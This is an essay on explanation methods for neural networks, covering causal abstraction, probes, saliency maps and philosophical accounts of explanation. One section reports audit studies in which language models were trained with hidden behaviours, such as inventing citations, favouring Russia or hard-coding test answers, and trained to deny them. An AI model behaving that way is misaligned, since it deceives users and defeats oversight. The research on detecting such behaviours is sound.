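Psychologists study abstract reasoning in children and animals with a task about two pairs of objects. The right response is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A researcher who wants to know how a network does this task can proceed as follows:

1. Propose an algorithm. For example, compare the first pair and store the result as $B_1$, compare the second pair and store the result as $B_2$, and output "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$.
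2. Choose an *alignment map*, a function that matches the network's internal states to the variables of the algorithm.
3. Run the network on two inputs. Say the first is two circles followed by a star and a square, so $B_1$ is "same", $B_2$ is "different" and the output is "no". The second is a circle and a star followed by two squares, so $B_1$ is "different" and $B_2$ is "same".
4. Run the first input again, but replace the part of the internal state that stands for $B_1$ with the corresponding part from the second input. Now $B_1$ and $B_2$ are both "different", so if the network uses the algorithm, its output should change to "yes".

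*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. When the two outputs are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Choosing the map is the difficult step, because networks often spread a variable over many units. Suppose a layer has two units, with values $h_1 = B_1 + B_2$ and $h_2 = B_1 - B_2$, where each $B$ is 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". The two inputs above give the states (1, 1) and (1, −1). Swapping the first unit changes nothing, and swapping the second changes both variables at once. But a map can convert the state into new coordinates, $(h_1+h_2)/2$ and $(h_1-h_2)/2$, which equal $B_1$ and $B_2$. The researcher swaps the first coordinate and converts back, which gives (0, 0), the correct state when both variables are 0. The map has to be reversible so that she can convert back without losing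 information.

In practice, a program learns the map from many swaps while the network's weights stay fixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes earlier work on a network trained to compare pairs. The researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of units until they rotated the coordinates of a layer, much as in the two-unit example.

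### A map for every algorithm

Rotations are linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that does the task, with an accuracy of 100%. Their theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can;
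- different inputs produce different internal states at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it;
- the network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right output for every input.

The last assumption limits "any algorithm" to algorithms that already agree with the network on every ordinary input, so the theorem doesn't imply that an image classifier plays chess. The second assumption can fail, because a ReLU discards information by turning all negative numbers into zero. Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if their weights are exact real numbers. They also tested 1,280,000 inputs on a small trained network of another type and found no two with the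 same internal state.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the perfect score comes from. Suppose the inputs are numbered. Since each has its own internal state, the map can give input 7 the coordinates (7, 7) and input 12 the coordinates (12, 12). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so a lookup table can recover the value of any variable in any algorithm. Replacing input 7's first coordinate with input 12's gives (12, 7), which no input produces. The map must convert this back into an internal state, but nothing yet determines which one. We therefore work out what the algorithm would output for input 7 with its variable taken from input 12, and choose an unused internal state from which the network gives that output. We then do the same for every other swap.

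The algorithm passes the test because the map already contains the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only a distinct state for each input and the ability to produce each output.

### Language models that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps, using reversible neural networks of various sizes. They began with a network with three layers of 16 units that compared pairs correctly more than 99% of the time. Linear maps were substantially less accurate in the third layer, which might suggest that the network no longer keeps the two comparisons separate there. Non-linear maps were close to perfect in every layer. Even for a network with random weights, the most complex map was over 80% accurate.

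They then used Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from every stage of training. In each test sentence, two people find something and one gives it to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi is the giver, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second.

Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the non-linear map reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of all four sizes tested. The 410-million-parameter model began to answer correctly after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map fitted it almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including the one before training began. The untrained models do not meet the theorem's last assumption, so the experiment shows that the map can succeed in cases the proof does not cover.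 After a swap, these models gave the right names, which they could not do without the map.

The learned maps did not fit one proposed algorithm for the pairs task, which stores a full copy of the first object. Accuracy stayed around 50% for every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 examples, the non-linear map scored over 99% on those same examples, so it probably lacked the capacity to memorise the full set of 1,280,000.

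### How far the likeness to the horoscope goes

Sutter and colleagues do not discuss Kitcher and Salmon, but their proof has a similar structure.

| | Kitcher and Salmon | Sutter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fact to explain | Kennedy's death on a certain day | a network's outputs on a task |
| Proposed explanation | the planets at his birth | any algorithm for the task |
| Left unrestricted | the relevance relation | the alignment map |
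| Also required | the statement about the planets is true | the five assumptions |
| Conclusion | the planets explain the death | the network implements the algorithm |

Kitcher and Salmon's "perfect answer" is the closest match. Its conditional about the planets brings the date of death into the answer, just as the map brings in the algorithm's outputs. The rules for judging explanations don't detect this in either case, because they apply to the result and not to how it was obtained.

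Kitcher and Salmon's construction needs only a true statement and takes a few lines, while the theorem's assumptions can fail and a suitable map may be too complicated to learn. A more important difference is that Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's requirement that "because" cite a cause excludes the horoscope but not the contrived algorithms. Every swap really changes the network's internal state, and the output changes as a result. So the theorem shows that restricting explanations to causes is not enough when we are also free to decide what the causal variables are.

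Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with an older debate about computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if implementing a program requires only a mapping between physical states and program states, then physical systems implement far too many programs. David Chalmers and others replied that the parts of the system must also affect one another as the parts of the program do, including in situations that never arise. Causal abstraction makes this reply precise, and the theorem shows that the reply fails when the mapping is unrestricted.

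### Should the map be linear?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. Sutter and colleagues tested this remedy on networks whose algorithm they had fixed in advance. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which can also be computed as "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to store the intermediate results of the first version and another to store those of the second. The table gives the accuracy of maps from the second layer onwards.

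| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | the same | near 100% | near 100% |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Q and (P or R) | about 75% | near 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | the same | near 100% | near 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 65% | near 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, while non-linear maps did not distinguish between the two. This is good evidence that restricting the maps to linear ones helps the test distinguish between algorithms. It doesn't show that networks normally store information linearly, because the training forced these networks to keep each intermediate result in its own group of units, where a linear map could easily find it.

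The evidence about ordinary networks is mixed. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linear representations for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks, but note that all of them assumed a linear map would find the relevant structure if it was there. A linear map could still have failed, so its successes are some evidence that these representations are linear. But a study that looks only for linear representations can't show that there are no others. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a clear exception in 2024, in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position in the sequence.

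Language models also represent the days of the week as points on a circle, but a linear map can still pick out the plane that contains the circle, and a researcher can then swap both of the plane's coordinates together. As of their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model shown to store a causal variable non-linearly.

The way networks compute also gives a reason to expect linear storage, independent of the needs of the test. A layer usually starts by computing weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use whatever is stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues reply that networks as a whole compute non-linear functions, so linear storage isn't guaranteed. In their language-model experiment, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. They were inclined to take this as support for linear storage, but said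 they could not justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even a linear map may contribute some of the answers.

The restriction therefore has some support as a hypothesis about networks, but researchers also have a practical reason to adopt it, because without it any algorithm would pass the test. It is more reliable for positive results, since a linear map that fits well probably means the network stores something close to the proposed variable. When no linear map fits, as in the third layer of the pairs network, the variable may be absent or stored in another form.

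### Measuring what the map contributes

Researchers had faced a similar problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a property such as a word's part of speech from a network's internal states. A powerful probe may learn the property by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a *control task*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these labels. The network can't have learned the labels, so the probe's success on them should come from its own learning. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. In predicting parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy.

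This gives researchers a reason to prefer simple probes without assuming that networks store everything linearly. The method is still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). But a control task can mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 19.80 points, the lowest of the probes compared, although another test had suggested that this probe was the least able to learn the task by itself. One explanation is that internal states identify the word, so a probe can look up even a random label.

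In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise the vocabulary. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) instead measure how compactly one can describe the labels using the internal states, which penalises a probe's complexity.

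The same subtraction works for alignment maps, with an untrained network as the control, much as randomised networks are used to test saliency maps. In the main Pythia experiment, the non-linear map scored about 100% on the 410-million-parameter model both before and after the model was trained, so the difference is about zero. The test sentences were new, but they reused names the map had already seen. When Sutter and colleagues also used new names, the map failed on the untrained model and remained perfect on the trained one. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. A non-linear map can therefore pass a fair test, so banning all such maps would exclude more than necessary.

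### Several circuits in one network

Even strict limits on the map don't guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network computed exclusive OR with two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers matched an algorithm's variables to groups of units, without rotations or other transformations.

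In one search, they started from the algorithm and tested only two candidates. Both fitted the network perfectly, each in several places. In the other, they started from the network and looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute the function without the rest. They found many circuits that never made an error, and several consistent ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates.

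Méloux and colleagues fixed the behaviour to be explained and the standard of success, so the explanations don't differ because they answer different questions. They call two explanations incompatible if the algorithms differ, or if the same algorithm is located in different parts of the network. This seems too strict for explanations that concern different parts of the network. A network may contain two circuits that each suffice for the output, just as Alice had two sufficient causes for her tan, and a full explanation would mention both. Several interpretations of the same circuit are harder to accept, because they give conflicting accounts of what the same units compute.

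The results come from tiny networks and simple logical functions. With so few possible inputs, many descriptions will fit, and larger tasks may rule some of them out. Méloux and colleagues also consider no longer requiring an explanation to be unique, only that it help people predict or control the network.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They separate the claim that a network implements an algorithm from the claim that the algorithm explains what the network does, and they are willing to let the first claim be easy to satisfy. Any map between the two tells us how to intervene on the network to get any result that the algorithm allows, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others.

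They illustrate how easily this can be done with another method for the pairs task. It compares the first pair and stores the result as $D_1$, computes the final answer from all four objects at once and stores it as $D_2$, and then outputs $D_2$. No step compares the second pair separately. But $D_2$ records whether the two comparisons agree, so we can define $B_2$ as "same" when $D_1 = D_2$ and "different" otherwise. With this definition, the method implements the original algorithm. However, to change $B_1$ alone, we also have to replace the rule that produces $D_2$.

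Geiger and colleagues concede too much when they say that, for a single network and a fixed set of inputs, it is hard to see what more a causal explanation could provide. Building the map from the proof requires first working out the algorithm's output for every swap, so the control it gives reveals almost nothing about how the network reaches its outputs. They also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the maps even with multilayer reversible networks, but that is true mainly of the algorithm that copies the first object. For most of the other algorithms, the learned maps were close to perfect.

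Their condition on explanation is more persuasive. People usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried. If a child uses the original algorithm for shapes and faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also manage pairs of arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables that helped predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task. They expect the right restriction on maps to vary with the kind of system and with what people want to explain, so explanation again depends partly on context, as it does for van Fraassen.

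Generalisation is a better restriction than linearity because it tests the explanation directly, but the result depends on which new inputs one tries. In the experiment with the logical formula, the non-linear maps still fitted both algorithms on fresh random inputs. In the Pythia experiment, new names were a good choice because even an untrained model's internal states differ from word to word, so a flexible map can memorise them. A researcher who didn't know this might have tested only new sentences and concluded that the untrained model implemented the algorithm.

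## Faults nobody suspected: what background knowledge of machine learning can rule out

Researchers needed background knowledge about untrained models to choose new names for testing the alignment maps. The two-level reply to Kitcher and Salmon also depends on such knowledge, because it uses accepted science to rule out some factors before the questioner's interests select among the rest. Astronomers and doctors know enough to rule out the horoscope, but engineers often can't say in advance which features of a picture or a prompt a network might use.

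Researchers can test how much the field's knowledge rules out by giving people a network with a fault they have no reason to suspect. If background knowledge and explanation methods are together enough to identify what is relevant, people should find the fault.

### A hospital tag that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a trained network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. They wanted to find out whether explanations would reveal this to her.

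They used X-rays of hands (labelled by age group), X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal in the training images of one class. The signal was a tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether the network relied on the signal, they added it to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then counted how often the output changed to the signal's class. They called a network faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

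For the case where the engineer suspects the tag, the researchers compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using the structural similarity index, which gives identical maps a score of 1. They measured false alarms by making the same comparison for a normal network, which ignores the tag.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
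|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty networks' maps highlighted the tag, but for the dog pictures, the normal networks' maps were almost as close to the ideal, and closer when made with plain gradients. Clark and colleagues later found similar results with watermarks. When the signal was a blurred background, all the methods performed poorly, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

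An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at images without one. For such images, the similarity between a faulty network's maps and a normal network's was 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. This conclusion is compatible with the lower scores, even though their own rule of thumb treats 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. A difference between two maps doesn't show which network is faulty, two normal networks might differ just as much, and the engineer in the example has only one network.

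The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when they were among the concepts tested, and it was less prone to false alarms than the maps. When the tag and the stripes were left out, the results for the other concepts showed no statistically detectable sign of the fault.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible spurious signals. Among those who weren't, people who saw only the classifier's outputs gave the faulty version a median rating of 4, and people who also saw explanations gave it 3, whichever of three methods produced them. Among those who were warned, the median was 2 for people who saw TCAV explanations and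 3 for people who saw explanations from either of the other two methods.

Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure, because no group clearly rejected the faulty classifier unless it had been warned. That is a little harsh, since people who had no warning rated the normal classifier 4 and the faulty one 3 when they used either SmoothGrad or TCAV, so the explanations made some difference. But a rating of 3 does not show that people knew the classifier relied on a tag.

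### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information about such faults than people can see in them. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier. For each planted signal, they used simple computer-generated pictures of shapes to train 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the explanations of the other 30.

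On one of the two picture collections, the judge classified the network correctly at least 98% of the time from only an Integrated Gradients map. It did so even for pictures that did not contain the signal and did not belong to the class it was planted in, where a person would see nothing unusual. On the other collection, it was right between 59% and 69% of the time for such pictures, compared with 50% for guessing.

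The paper's title refers to unknown correlations, but the judge had learned from networks with the same fault. An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag has no such networks to learn from. The maps contain the information, but she lacks the background knowledge to interpret it.

Some faults cannot appear in a saliency map of the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers planted a patch in the training images, and the network then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, but the network had made the mistake because the patch was missing, and the researchers could show this only by going back to the training images. Other shortcuts are rare or change position. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that a map may not reveal these in every image, even if the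 model uses them consistently.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted faults in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator agent, itself a language model, could submit ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour.

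Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, which used another language model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal states raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points for models with stronger training against confessing.

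One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A tool that labels internal features found some related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but thinking of the right one is hard.

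*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that needs no such hypothesis. It retrains a limited number of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and completions, which reveals hidden behaviours even if nobody knows what triggers them. So far it has worked in controlled settings, and its developers say that it still needs comparison with other methods. It shows what a model does, but researchers still have to find out why.

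Behaviours that arise naturally may be harder to explain than planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected responses to ordinary prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, the model Gemma-3-27B claimed that a short program called with the numbers 10 and 2 returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns values from 2 to 11. The names of the program's two parameters had caused the mistake, which occurred in only 1 of 30 responses after an investigating agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

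They then gave another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the model's internal states did not improve these predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours. The tools' outputs almost always described both the feature in question and the behaviour. But the tool that describes internal states in ordinary language produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

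The agent was not allowed to run experiments because running the edit would have given away the answer. The result therefore doesn't apply to tools that work by intervention. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour is easier to spot because it activates concepts unrelated to the prompt. A natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt.

They also looked at four published cases in which researchers used one of these tools to find the cause of a strange output. In each case, the language model Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated responses. General knowledge of how people build language models was enough to suggest this cause, but not to confirm it.

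### Four kinds of background knowledge

Engineers know a network's *architecture*, the arithmetic it performs, so they can rule out anything that never enters the calculation. If a classifier receives only pixels, the name of the image file can't affect its output, even if a person would find the name informative. But knowing the architecture doesn't rule out counting a pixel as relevant merely because it has some path to the output, and nearly every pixel has one. It also doesn't settle what the internal states represent, as the dispute over restricting alignment maps to linear ones showed.

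Knowledge of the *training data* rules out features that the network couldn't have associated with a label. If no training picture had a tag, the network can't have learned that tags indicate horses. This knowledge doesn't rule out features that are associated with a label, even if the network doesn't rely on them. If a director's name occurs mostly in positive film reviews, for example, a classifier trained on the reviews may or may not rely on it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, therefore searches for such associations, then runs a causal test on the trained model.

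People seldom know their data this well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same accidental associations as the training images, so accuracy stays high and nobody has a reason to look for a fault. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) presents a method for locating a network's shortcuts in an image, but the method starts from sensitive attributes that the auditor already knows.

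*Interventions* rule out features if adding or removing them doesn't change the output. In the 2022 experiment, adding the tag hardly ever changed a normal network's output, so the tag was the wrong explanation for that network even though its maps highlighted it. But interventions don't rule out any change that affects the output, even if there is no clear reason for the effect. Karvonen and colleagues found that a slight rewording could change the name of a story's main character from Sarah to Anna, and they left such cases out of their tests because they saw no apparent reason for the effect.

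An intervention can also show that something matters without showing which of its properties matters. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, give the example of scurvy. In the eighteenth century, James Lind showed that lemons were an effective remedy, and the British navy began issuing them to all sailors in 1797. For more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes or used West Indian limes, which made the remedy less effective. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures. Similarly, a network that changes its output when a tag appears may be responding to the tag's lettering, brightness or position.

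The *known failures* of explanation methods exclude relations such as being bright in a Guided Backpropagation map, at least when the question is why a network chose one label over another. They don't exclude the scores of any method that nobody has yet shown to fail. Failure on one task also doesn't reliably predict failure on others. Guided Backpropagation failed the randomisation tests, but in 2022 its maps came closest to the ideal when the network relied on the tag. Its maps also produced the most false alarms.

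### The complete computation

Together, this knowledge excludes the Danube, the file name and a tag that the network ignores, but it still doesn't select an answer. Suppose someone asks why a network output "pre-puberty" for an X-ray, and an engineer gives her every pixel value, every weight and the result of every step. According to Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher proposed in 2021 that such a list is a deductive-nomological explanation, with the weights in place of the laws. They argued that making an explanation more complicated doesn't stop it from being one, though they did not claim it would be a good one.

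The list is true. It includes the causes of the output, so the causal account of Harding and colleagues doesn't exclude it. It also implies the output and rules out every other label, so by van Fraassen's rules it favours the topic as strongly as Kitcher and Salmon's perfect answer does, and it does so without a contrived conditional.

Yet the complete computation rarely shows whether the output depended on a particular input. For example, a network might have two inputs, $t$ for the tag and $b$ for the shape of the bones, each either 1 or 0, and output "pre-puberty" if $3t + b$ is greater than 2. For a tagged X-ray of a young child's hand, the complete computation is $3 + 1 = 4$, which is greater than 2. A second network with the same threshold uses $t + 3b$ and also gets 4. To find out whether either output depended on the tag, we have to set $t$ to 0 and recalculate. The first network's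 total falls to 1 and its output changes, while the second's falls to 3 and its output stays the same.

With two inputs, anybody can do this in their head. ResNet-50, one of the networks in the 2022 experiment, has about 25 million weights, and reading them at one per second would take about 290 days. A computer can process them all in a fraction of a second, but somebody still has to decide which change to try.

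Railton didn't expect anyone to write out an ideal explanatory text, but for a neural network, a file on a disk comes close to being one. In principle, every question about how the network responds to its inputs can be answered from that file, so we can't tell from the file which question someone has asked.

Páez denies that the list is an explanation, but some of his reasons are weak. He argues that nobody can verify which weights produced the output, because many different sets of weights would make equally accurate networks. The training data don't determine the weights, but an engineer who has the trained network can read them. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, notes that developers know all the fundamental details of how such a system works. Páez also says that laws must be general and that a trained network is only a collection of particular numbers.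 But those numbers define a function for infinitely many inputs, and earlier in the same chapter he compares models to laws of nature for that reason.

He is more convincing when he says that people can't relate the weights to recognisable features of the input. According to Schuster and Boge, a complete description is the most faithful explanation, but nobody can grasp it, and every simplification leaves something out. They cite Anders Søgaard, who treats this trade-off as minimising a weighted sum of the explanation's size and its discrepancy from the model. No fact about the network determines how much each should count. Someone debugging a model needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust one output.

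### Stating the purpose

Schuster and Boge therefore favour pluralism, the view that different methods suit different purposes. The best argument for their view is that a clearly stated purpose often makes the question precise enough to answer with existing knowledge. If an engineer wants to know whether a classifier will work at a hospital that doesn't tag its X-rays, the relevant features are those whose absence would change the output, and she can test for the tag by removing it. Boge and Mosig describe physicists who removed certain physical information from a network's training data. The network's performance collapsed, which was evidence that it had been using the information, though the experiment didn't show how.

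The engineer in the 2022 experiment had a clear purpose but didn't know about the tag. On van Fraassen's account, people usually ask because they don't know which relevant statement is true, so "because of the tag" was a relevant answer before anyone thought of it. The experiment shows that explanation methods often fail to find the answer, which is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that the engineer's purpose failed to determine which answers were relevant.

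A harder problem is that purposes are usually vague. "Make sure the classifier is reliable" doesn't specify which hospitals, patients or scanners matter, and different choices make different features relevant.

### Is the knowledge settled enough?

A sceptic could object that machine learning has too little settled knowledge to fill the role of an accepted science. Fleisher reports that researchers disagree about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean, and that some critics therefore doubt whether the research is useful. Schuster and Boge add that there is usually no ground truth to check an explanation against. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that their results often failed to carry over from one training method to another, and they say nobody knows which method best represents future models.

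Communities also differ in what they accept. Adebayo and colleagues say that judging whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes expertise in the subject. A radiologist knows that a hospital tag has no clinical bearing on a child's age, but an engineer without medical knowledge might regard it as a fair clue. If relevance depends on what a community accepts, as Lloyd and Anderson hold, the radiologist and the engineer could accept different explanations, much as astronomers and astrologers do.

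The radiologist and the engineer disagree about whether the network *should* use the tag, but they can find out whether it does by removing the tag and seeing what happens. Astrology can't be tested this way because nobody can move the planets. Many why-questions in machine learning concern a single network, and an experiment on that network can settle them without any general theory.

The reply doesn't work when no clean experiment is available. One such case, which Karvonen and colleagues mention, is whether a language model behaved as it did because it had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. Removing every sign of a test from the prompt may change other things too. For questions like this the sceptic has a good case, and we may have to answer "I don't know", as Dick did about smoking.

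### Aiming for understanding

Some philosophers think that explanation is the wrong goal. Boge and Mosig count Páez and Stefan Buijsman among the critics who hold that the outputs of these methods are nothing like the claims that make up an explanation. Páez prefers the term "understandable AI", and he judges understanding by how successfully a person can use the system. This view explains well why the complete computation fails, since someone can have the whole list and be unable to use it.

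It also permits useful simplifications. Buijsman suggested to Páez that a simple model built to imitate a network could serve as a template for explaining a single output, once someone filled in the details of the case. Páez replied that such a model never matches the original exactly, so it can't meet the usual requirement that explanations be true. On his view, the model need only be true enough to produce understanding.

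Fleisher uses a similar idea to defend LIME. Critics say LIME's linear model works differently from the network and sometimes gives different predictions, so it offers only a rationalisation. He answers that idealised scientific models also misrepresent their subjects but still provide genuine understanding.

This is a good answer to the claim that any inaccuracy disqualifies an explanation, but it doesn't remove the need to decide what is relevant, because whether a simplification is acceptable depends on what somebody wants to understand. A model without friction helps explain why a ball speeds up as it rolls down a slope, but not why it eventually stops on level ground. Judging understanding by success in using a system raises the same difficulty. An engineer who correctly predicts the network's output for every tagged X-ray might seem to understand it, but could then fail to predict its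 outputs at a hospital that doesn't use tags.

Scientists who seek understanding may still need explanation, too. Emily Sullivan has argued that scientists can use an opaque model to understand the world if enough evidence connects the model to its subject. Boge and Mosig say that Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept this only for a weak notion of understanding. Scientists can learn a great deal about proteins from the structures that DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts, but they do not thereby understand *why* proteins fold as they do, because that requires an explanation.

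Boge and Mosig agree that scientists need explanation methods to make further progress, but don't think scientists have to understand how the whole network behaves. It may be enough to know which features it has learned, as in the physics example. They add that any explanation reached this way should be testable. That requirement would rule out the sentence about the Danube but not the complete computation, which would easily meet it.
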